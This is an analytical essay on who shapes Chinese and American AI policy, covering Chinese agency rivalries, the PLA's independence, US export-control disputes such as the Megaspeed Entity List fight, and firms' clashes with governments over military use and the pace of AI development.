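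Career interests also influence local officials. In 2025 many rushed to adopt models from DeepSeek, a Chinese startup whose R1 model had just matched leading American ones. In a 2025 paper, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, attributed part of that rush to officials' wish to attract investment and look competent. Liaoning province has promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A foreign analyst who adds up such projects learns what local officials think their superiors will reward, which may differ from what China's leaders planned.

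### Swings between control and promotion

Carnegie's paper attributes the course of Chinese AI policy to how technologically strong China's leaders believe the country to be and how well the economy is doing. In this account, leaders tighten control when both look good and loosen it to help companies when both look bad. Sheehan was one of the paper's two authors, so it doesn't independently confirm his guide.

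From 2017 to early 2020, officials thought China was catching up in AI. The science ministry led, investment was heavy, and regulation was minimal. Confidence then rose as Chinese firms came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took over the lead and wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices.

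OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the United States had restricted chip exports, and Chinese leaders concluded that their companies had fallen behind. China's economy had grown only 3.1 percent in 2022. The CAC at first carried on as before, and in April 2023 it published a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections and suggested specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

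The NDRC signed that final rule second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Carnegie treats the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence. According to Sheehan, the top leadership had responded to ChatGPT by putting the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across the ministries, but never made this public. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group to do this, but can't confirm it. The NDRC's rise is therefore better documented than how it coordinates policy, and nobody outside seems to know whether the coordination works.

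The NDRC's role has kept growing. It now leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the NDRC also led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Analysts often describe the NDRC as the agency for growth and the CAC as the agency for control. These labels are rough, since the NDRC's review of the Manus deal stopped a foreign investment.

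Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Carnegie's two conditions have pointed in opposite directions, because China's AI companies are strong but its economy is weak. Carnegie thought this made policy harder to predict and called it the first such divergence since 2017. But its own account of 2017 to 2020 suggests an earlier one. The economy was growing at about 6.5 percent a year while officials still thought China was behind in AI, and policy was loose. If that period is any guide, technological confidence affects policy more than growth does, and control should have tightened again after DeepSeek.

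The evidence from late 2026 mostly fits this. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified during the year, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content. The same publisher put economic growth at 4.5 percent in the third quarter. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict exports of advanced AI models. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passes any of three thresholds:

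- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the first threshold but four above the second.

Officials are also still promoting AI. On 26 November the National Data Administration, which sits under the NDRC, published a draft meant to encourage AI innovation by clarifying property rights in data, according to a note from the law firm Kangxin, *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). A single planner could easily want both drafts, to give Chinese developers more data and keep the resulting models under Chinese control. Two agencies with different jobs could also have written them with little discussion between them.

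The draft export rule conflicts with the companies' interests. Chinese firms have won users abroad by publishing their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the curbs will hamper these firms as models grow, and notes that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters. The commerce ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and has promised to exempt technology that is already public and to simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. A final rule much milder than the draft, as happened in 2023, would be good evidence that firms still have influence.

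### Fragmented authoritarianism and recentralisation

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of such bargaining in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam, and found that authority below the top was split among ministries and provinces. A province has the same formal rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other binding orders. A large project needed the consent of many bodies, which officials obtained by bargaining or by passing disputes up to leaders who had little time for them. Political scientists call this system "fragmented authoritarianism", in which the party tolerates no rival but no single official below its leaders can settle a question that crosses departments.

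The opposing view is that Xi has recentralised power since taking over in 2012. He turned several informal party groups into permanent commissions, ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and disciplined officials on a huge scale. On this view, ministries may still disagree, but they cannot hold out once the leaders have decided.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek see China's AI policymaking as fragmented. In their account, the CAC favours strict rules, the science and industry ministries lean towards lenient ones, and influence shifts between them as priorities change. The softened rule of 2023 supports this view, as does the slow progress of a general AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both promised to send the law to the legislature, but by April 2025 it had given way to economic worries. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*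 (2026), an automated news digest, reports that officials were again planning legislation in November 2026, with no date set. The creation of the National Data Administration in 2023 also looks like a bargain. It took some power over data from the CAC, but its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a compromise.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek's forecast has proved less accurate. They expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence as leaders refocused on economic growth. But by 2026 Sheehan was describing the science ministry's role in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect. The ministry had also co-written the export restrictions, despite its reputation for leniency.

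Other evidence suggests that power has been recentralised. The leadership changed course within months of ChatGPT's release, and in 2023 it moved much of science policy under a party commission. The Manus review overrode a deal between the company's owners and a rich foreign buyer. Officials have also spoken about AI in very similar terms. In October 2026 Ding told foreign business leaders that international cooperation on AI should promote shared prosperity and safeguard common security, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ten days later Foreign Minister Wang Yi used almost the same words about working with the United States, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Shared phrases are weak evidence, though, because officials can repeat them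 and still disagree about decisions such as an export licence.

The NDRC's unpublished assignment is evidence for both theories. Leaders would have had little reason to appoint a coordinator if the ministries already worked together, and a weak leadership could not have made the appointment matter. The theories conflict less than they first seem to, because one is mainly about how many disputes arise and the other about who can end them. Xi seems able to end disputes, but most AI questions probably never reach him. A foreign government trying to predict a major choice, such as whether to sign a treaty, would do best to study the top leaders. To predict how officials will define a reportable AI incident, it would do better to study the CAC and the standards committees.

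### Does the military act apart from the leadership?

Lieberthal and Oksenberg's evidence came from energy projects, so it may not carry over to the armed forces. The PLA is the party's army and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Foreign officials have nonetheless suspected several times that it acted without its leaders' knowledge.

On 11 January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The foreign ministry did not confirm the test for 12 days. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA had probably gone ahead without consulting other important parts of the government. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, writing in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2008, instead treated the test as the product of a long technical programme that leaders had approved, with too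 little thought about how other countries would react. Under either account, the foreign ministry may not have known about the test. The accounts differ on how much the silence reveals about Hu Jintao, China's leader at the time.

Four years later to the day, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing to meet Hu. When Gates asked about it, Hu and the other civilians in the room seemed surprised. Gates later spoke of signs of a disconnect between China's military and civilian leaders. The military may have timed the flight to embarrass Gates or Hu, but engineers choose the date of a first flight partly by weather and readiness. Photographs of the aircraft on the runway had circulated online for weeks, so Hu could have known about the aircraft without knowing it would fly that morning, or he could have feigned surprise.

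The third case is the balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, until an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. The Chinese government called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. American officials said it belonged to a military surveillance programme that had sent balloons over more than 40 countries. In June, President Biden said Xi hadn't known where the balloon was. That would explain why China risked a planned visit by the US secretary of state for so little gain. But it was also convenient for Biden to spare Xi the blame while trying to repair relations. If the wind did push the balloon off its route, the timing may not have been chosen by anyone in Beijing.

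In each of these cases, the leader had probably approved the programme, or at least allowed it, and the dispute is about whether he knew of a particular event. None of them shows commanders disobeying an order. A programme that runs for years is good evidence of what the leadership wants, but the date of one test is much weaker evidence that the leadership meant to send a message. A Chinese diplomat who denies knowing about the test may be telling the truth.

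PLA units are now buying a lot of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek's model and can carry out support missions by itself. These purchases are in line with Xi's call at the 2022 party congress for faster development of "intelligent" combat capabilities. Contract notices show what units want to buy but very little about how commanders would use it in a crisis, which is probably where any gap between leaders and the military over AI would be.

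Xi has removed most of the high command. On 21 September 2026 the Politburo decided to expel two generals from the party: Zhang Youxia, formerly the most senior officer in the PLA, and Liu Zhenli, the former chief of its joint staff. Both had already lost their military posts. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the charges as bribery, disloyalty and forming "self-serving cliques". Mint's *China expels 2 top generals 'disloyal' to CCP* notes that only two active members, including Xi, remain on the seven-seat Central Military Commission.

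The removals reached people who connect the military to industry. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* names a senior official of the commission that joins military and civilian development, a former party secretary of the industry ministry, and former heads of several state arms companies. The article relays reporting from the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the party.

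Observers disagree about whether the purge shows Xi's control to be strong or weak. Su Tzu-yun, a defence researcher in Taiwan quoted by the Tribune, thinks the vacancies could strengthen Xi's hold on the military while weakening the commission itself. Chen Pokong, a US-based commentator, sees the removal of Xi's own associates as a sign that his control is slipping. Su seems closer to the truth, because a leader who had lost control of the army could hardly have removed its top general. But Zhang had long been regarded as Xi's ally, so if the charges are true, Xi misjudged for years what was happening just below him. If they are false, they show mainly that officers can be removed without warning. Either way, two people can't closely supervise how a very large military uses AI, and frightened officers may be slow to report mistakes.

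### Telling a firm from the state

The PLA's private suppliers also leave outsiders guessing whether a civilian model will end up in a weapon. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, rivals prepare for the worst, because a peaceful government can't prove that it is peaceful and an aggressive one can hide its plans.

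Earlier writers traced the difficulty to the technology, since a large AI model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports with few changes. Kot adds two features of the country that holds the technology. One is how far private firms must serve the state's aims (state-business relations). The other is how far civilian and defence industries share technology, people and factories (civil-military integration). They help explain why the American government worries much more about advanced chips in China than about the more advanced ones made in Taiwan.

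In the thesis, Kot tested the idea by tracing American policy towards China from 1949 to 2025, using the strictness of US export controls as a stand-in for how threatening American officials found Chinese technology. Kot also collected the entries on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, and used a language model to sort the official reasons for each listing.

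In the 1990s, as China privatised small state firms and gave the managers of larger ones more freedom, American officials came to believe they could separate civilian buyers from military ones. Under rules from 1996, a Chinese civilian buyer could import without a licence a computer more than three times as powerful as a military buyer could. Under Xi, the party gained more influence inside companies and pursued "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. The number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 the United States moved to restrictions on advanced chips that covered every buyer in China.

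Kot concludes that falling distinguishability pushed American controls towards whole-country bans. The timing fits, but the long period provides less evidence than its length suggests. American controls also loosened in the 1980s, which Kot attributes to a wish to build China up against the Soviet Union, not to any change in how easily civilians could be told from soldiers. That leaves essentially one change, after about 2018, when general hostility between the two countries was also growing and could have caused both the suspicion of Chinese firms and the controls. Low distinguishability does not always lead to strict controls, since American allies eased their embargo in 1958, when the Chinese state ran practically the whole economy. Kot acknowledges that a single case can't establish a general rule, and leaves Chinese views of American firms for later research.

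The thesis is better supported as an account of how American officials reason. Distinguishability, as Kot stresses, is a perception, and it can be wrong about a particular company. The phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai sued the US Defense Department for listing them as Chinese military companies. A US court provisionally sided with Xiaomi in March 2021, and the department then agreed to drop it from the list. In October 2024 the department removed Hesai but relisted it at once, and a court upheld the new listing in July 2025. Some analysts suspect that the department backs down to avoid disclosing secret evidence, so even a removal doesn't establish what a company was doing.

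A Chinese firm that looks like part of the state from abroad may still have its own aims. DeepSeek is privately held, yet Carnegie cites reports that provincial authorities screen its potential investors and have told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. Officials would have less reason to do this if they were sure the company and its engineers wanted what the state wants. These controls also suggest that officials could probably make DeepSeek help the military if leaders asked.

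## Who shapes America's AI conduct, and where they differ

Outsiders can follow American disputes over AI much more easily than Chinese ones. Cabinet secretaries criticise each other on television, officials leak what colleagues said in closed meetings, and company founders publish essays against government policy. An analyst in Beijing therefore has plenty of evidence about what individual Americans want, but has more trouble telling which of them will get their way.

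### Who controls what

The president can settle almost any dispute inside the executive branch, because he appoints the heads of departments and can dismiss them. The departments hold separate legal powers. The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Treasury leads the talks with China on trade and AI. Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so he runs American diplomacy and the staff who coordinate the other departments. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys military AI and keeps its own list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

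The last column of the table is a rough reading of conduct since 2025, and individual officials depart from it.

| Actor | Main power over AI | Apparent priority |
|---|---|---|
| President | Settling disputes among departments; dismissing their heads | Economic deals, good relations with Xi, few limits on American AI |
| Treasury | Talks with China | In 2026, protecting the American lead |
| Commerce | Export licences and the Entity List | In 2026, avoiding Chinese retaliation |
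| State and the National Security Council | Diplomacy; coordination of departments | Tighter controls on China |
| Defense | Buying and using military AI | Military advantage, with few limits from suppliers |
| Intelligence agencies | Reports on rivals and smugglers; cyber operations | Secrets, and early warning |
| Congress | Laws, budgets, hearings | Tougher chip controls, in both parties |
| States | Safety and consumer laws | Varies; California and New York regulate most |
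| Courts | Suspending or striking down government acts | Whether an act is lawful |
| Frontier firms | Training and releasing models | Revenue and technical lead; some want coordinated restraint |
| Chip makers | Choosing and checking customers | Foreign sales |
| Scientists and laboratory staff | Research, public warnings, refusing work | Mixed |

Foreign analysts could easily overlook US states. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York has passed a similar law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If California's law survives, California officials may be the first to hear about an American AI accident, but they have no part in the incident channel with China.

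Laboratory staff can sometimes overturn a company's decision, though they have no formal veto. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. They have less influence over the state. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

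### Megaspeed: a year without a listing

In November 2026 the American cabinet quarrelled over why Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, was not on the Entity List. Being listed would have required the company to get a licence for American goods. Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies.

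A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides by majority vote which names to add. Its decisions have no legal effect until BIS publishes them.

In March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations to the list in one day, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge, promised tireless enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. By May BIS had drawn up a further list of Chinese chipmakers, but some officials wanted to hold it back to protect a trade deal, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the *Financial Times*. China then responded to American export controls by withholding rare earths, which American carmakers and arms makers need. Lutnick had introduced several of those controls, and UDN, summarising American newspapers, attributes his later caution to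 China's retaliation.

After October 2025, BIS added nobody to the list for more than a year. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report from June, said that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies during 2025, but that BIS had not published the decisions. The reported reason was Kessler's fear that listing Chinese companies would escalate tensions with Beijing.

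Officials from several departments had already agreed on over 100 names to list, but until that report, an analyst in Beijing could see only that the listings had stopped. He might have concluded that the United States had given them up in exchange for the trade truce. This would have helped him predict the next few months, but he would have misunderstood American intentions. After the report, he should have trusted the restraint less, because it depended on a few people at Commerce and a president who let them carry on, and BIS could publish the backlog at short notice.

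Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months before the government did. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, cite a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list that June.

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that Rubio sent him a memo setting out the problems with the company. Its sources are anonymous and mostly hostile to Lutnick, so the account may overstate how stubbornly he resisted.

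### Megaspeed: eighteen days in November

On 5 November, two days after midterm elections that went badly for Trump's party, Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Curi and Caputo report that Lutnick said he did not know and would look into it. Within days, a scandal at Nvidia put Megaspeed in the news, and the argument became public.

On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". He did not mention a vote, so it isn't clear whether the committee had already approved listing Megaspeed or was still arguing about it. The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* adds that he saw no need for new laws, because the government already had the powers and only had to use them.

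In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100, according to AP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Yet in 2025 Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Hindustan Times' *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, mentions that decision and reports that China chose not to import many of the chips. Bessent may have misspoken, or Trump may have changed his mind in private. Either way, an analyst could not safely rely on even a senior cabinet member's account of the president's policy.

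Counting departments would not have helped the analyst either, because four of the five that Bessent named wanted the listing, yet BIS did not publish it for months. Lutnick had the power to block it, and he seems to meet the test for having that power, because BIS would probably have published the listing much earlier if he had wanted it.

It is much less clear that Lutnick was defying the president. Bessent implied that he was, but on 16 November Trump told reporters that Lutnick "might've delayed it" to avoid a blow-up with China, and that he understood both sides. According to *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026), in the partisan outlet Townhall, which printed the remarks at length, Trump would not call either view right or wrong and said he would make a decision. He had probably tolerated the delay without settling the question, which fits GZERO Media's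 claim that he had known of the affair since the previous autumn.

Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* points out that Trump said this only hours after the White House ordered Commerce to tighten controls. The order produced the chip rule of 16 November, which Commerce pointedly attributed to the Treasury and the National Security Council. That evening, the United States had no settled intention about Megaspeed, a possibility Jervis had allowed for.

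A week later, on 23 November, BIS filed the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), an article on a small news site, BIS cited a significant risk of diversion in the rule but did not claim that any took place. BIS will normally refuse licences to all seven.

Bessent's side got what it wanted, but that doesn't establish that Trump agreed with it. Congress was about to force a decision. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a law giving Commerce 30 days to decide, and Democrats had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the department. Financial Express reports that Republican committee chairmen also asked Kessler to appear, and that Lutnick agreed to testify in the Senate on 10 December. Trump might still have preferred to wait and accepted the listing just to end the argument.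 On the day of the filing, Nvidia's board also reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during the scandal. Trump had intervened in his favour before the board acted.

An analyst can learn more from which companies BIS listed than from the fact that it listed any. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. DeepSeek and CXMT were not among them, so BIS apparently still avoided listing companies inside China, although Eastland and Diaz say that one of the seven is a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing may have had less practical effect than the news coverage suggested.

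McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would work, because the rule lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that other regulations already covered those chips. The omission could as easily be a lawyer's choice of wording as the quiet concession a suspicious reader in Beijing might see in it.

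### Hawks and doves who changed places

Bessent and Lutnick have switched sides on China, so calling Bessent a hawk and Lutnick a dove doesn't explain their quarrel. During the tariff fight of 2025, Bessent tried to calm relations with China while Lutnick brought in aggressive export controls. Both have kept the same jobs since, which counts against the maxim that officials' views depend on the posts they hold.

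UDN gives several reasons for Bessent's change. China was slow to buy the American goods it had promised to and slow to ship rare earths, and he had come to worry that China would overtake the United States in technology. He also feared that an out-of-control Chinese AI system could damage the American economy. That fear makes his combination of chip controls and an incident channel look more coherent than the public quarrel suggests.

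Lutnick's reasons are harder to determine. Reports from inside the government emphasize fear of Chinese retaliation. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that he argues chip sales make China dependent on American suppliers, which would give Washington a different kind of leverage. If he mainly fears retaliation, he is likely to tighten controls once American manufacturers find other sources of rare earths, but if he wants China to depend on American chips, he is likely to keep selling them.

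An analyst trying to predict policy would do better to ask what would change each man's mind, because a list of friends and enemies drawn up in 2025 would have been wrong about both of them by November 2026.

### When a firm refuses the military

In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, the American firm that makes the Claude models, let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

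The dispute shows that an American frontier firm can have aims its government strongly opposes, and can defend them in court. Either would be much harder for DeepSeek. An analyst in Beijing might therefore conclude that American companies are independent of the state.

He would be wiser to limit that conclusion to Anthropic's own conduct. On the evening of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement contained similar limits, though critics doubted the wording would hold. One supplier's refusal can delay a military programme and embarrass the government, but it changes what the armed forces do only if the other suppliers also refuse. By the four-power test, Anthropic had a good deal of power over Claude and much less over American military AI.

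### Firms and the president on pace

By September 2026 several heads of frontier firms were asking for more restraint than the president would accept. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, the head of rival firm xAI, endorsed the essay.

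Trump rejected the idea within two days. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Firms also disagreed with one another. According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and without legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It provided some of the outside checking that Amodei wanted, while still letting Trump say he had not slowed American AI.

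A Chinese official trying to predict how fast American AI would advance could have inferred from Trump's position that the government was unlikely to force companies to slow down, though companies could still choose to. Amodei's essay is fair evidence that he would accept a slower pace if his competitors did too. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down alone, because the step Anthropic took by itself, admitting evaluators, need not delay any training run.

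The official might also suspect the firms of self-interest. A limit on how quickly models improve could protect the leading companies, and a rule that covered Chinese laboratories would protect the American lead. Amodei has long argued for strict chip controls on China, which makes this suspicion easy to hold. But a company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to invite outsiders to examine its models. The firms could be both self-interested and sincerely worried about the technology, and a Chinese negotiator could test whether the worry is sincere by asking what they would accept that didn't favour them.

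### Did firms supply the story of a race?

The heads of American AI companies often justify their requests by saying that the United States is in a race with China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, claims that the firms did much to persuade the government of this story, and that it suited them.

The article has plenty of evidence that companies used the story. Just after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that America must win "the AI War". In comments on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, even one on copyright. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build artificial general intelligence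 (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. One official later concluded that this claim was a pitch for government money.

There is also evidence of access to policymakers. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, urged Congress to increase military spending on AI fivefold and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. People from that commission and related research centres later worked on Biden's chip controls. Under Trump, several senior AI advisers came from venture capital firms or Scale AI. The publication discloses that its main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, is among the groups it says shaped Biden's policy.

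Officials had their own reasons, however. Transformer itself dates American alarm to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He spoke of what chips could do for a rival's military, which would have worried officials without any advertising. But he gave the speech at an event run by an organisation that Schmidt had founded, so this example doesn't fully separate the government's thinking from the industry's.

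A stronger objection is that firms used the same story of a race to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic argued that the United States should win by keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also wanted Chinese AI to run on American hardware. Biden's policy was close to Anthropic's view and Trump's was closer to Nvidia's, at least until November 2026. If the story had determined policy, the change of president should have mattered less. Almost anyone in Washington seems able to cite the race as a reason for what they already wanted.

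There is strong evidence that Chinese firms compete hard with American ones, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders are racing to build AGI first. The article points out that China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI. It also compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is selective, since Alibaba alone promised in 2025 to spend about $50 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years. Several heads of Chinese AI companies also say they are pursuing AGI.

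The firms' influence therefore seems real but limited. They provided advisers and often-repeated arguments to officials who already had grounds for concern. An American official who now tells the Chinese government that the two countries are in a race may sincerely believe it, regardless of who first persuaded him.

### How Chinese analysts read the divisions

Chinese commentary often treats American policy as stable whoever is in charge. In August 2024, Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, and his Peking University colleagues Hu Ran and Zhao Jianwei wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese strategists assumed either candidate for president would put competition with China first. On that view, quarrels in Washington are mostly about methods. The disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick in November 2026 gives this view some support, since both claimed to be protecting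 America's position and differed over how to do it.

The response to Reuters' June 2026 report on the unpublished listings is a more specific example. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, called the decision to hold off, if true, a "positive signal" for stable relations. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged both countries to avoid a zero-sum contest. Neither is quoted asking which officials had held the listings back or how long those officials would keep their influence.

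Yet BIS had sent no signal. It had declined to answer questions about its silence, and the news came from people familiar with the committee's work, at least some of whom seem to have wanted the companies listed. Less than two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its own list of military-linked companies. It is simpler to explain these events as two departments acting under different laws than as a single actor reassuring and accusing Chinese companies in the same month.

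*Global Times* is a state-run newspaper whose editors choose which scholars to quote and what to print. Whatever the scholars thought privately, a hopeful comment may have been useful in June, when both governments wanted the truce to last. The article is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials wanted Americans to hear than of how Chinese analysts advise their leaders. When asked about the same report, the foreign ministry's spokesman condemned American misuse of export controls and did not mention any division.

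China's leaders behave as if Trump can restrain his officials. After Trump and Xi met in May, Trump described a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a good negotiating chip with China. Secretary of State Rubio told Congress in June that such sales were not up for negotiation. In September Xi pressed Trump directly to oppose Taiwanese independence, and in mid-November the package was still unresolved, according to Hindustan Times. A Chinese analyst who had believed Trump over Rubio would have correctly predicted the delay.

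But the same analyst would have done worse with chips. Trump defended Lutnick's caution on 16 November, but his government listed Megaspeed a week later. The president may restrain his officials more effectively when he only needs to delay, as with an arms sale, than when Congress and the newspapers are demanding action. Trump had also already shown a personal interest in bargaining over Taiwan, whereas he seems to have had no firm view about Megaspeed.

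American official documents can have effects in China that their writers probably didn't consider. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there told her group that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. These advocates may have understood that Washington was divided, but their opponents could quote the document as America's intention.

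A laboratory's statements can also mislead observers about government policy. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should build powerful AI first and restrict their rivals' access to chips. A Chinese analyst who read that essay as American strategy would have been roughly right under Biden, because several of his advisers agreed with it. An analyst who still treated Anthropic as a guide to the White House under Trump would not have foreseen his decision to sell H200s, and in September 2026 might have expected a slowdown that the president had already ruled out.

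## What official statements show when a government has several voices

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The next day in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for it. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The two remarks are compatible, since a president can reject rules from an international body and still accept limits he negotiated himself. But Chinese officials had to judge how much of the American government supported either one.

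An authoritative statement commits the people who can carry it out. A single official, agency or scholar may be sincere and well informed without committing anyone else. To tell the difference, an observer can look at the speaker's rank and control over the matter, the audience, how damaging it would be to go back on the statement, and whether other bodies repeat it.

The speaker's rank is the easiest part of an official statement to check. Chinese officials proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation during 2025, but Xi did not advocate it himself until that November, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. After that, ministries could not easily drop the plan.

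A senior official's statement is much weaker evidence of policy when the official doesn't control the decision. A week after telling CNBC that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100, Bessent described the more powerful H200 as the best chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He is one of the most senior people in the government, but the Commerce Department issues the licences.

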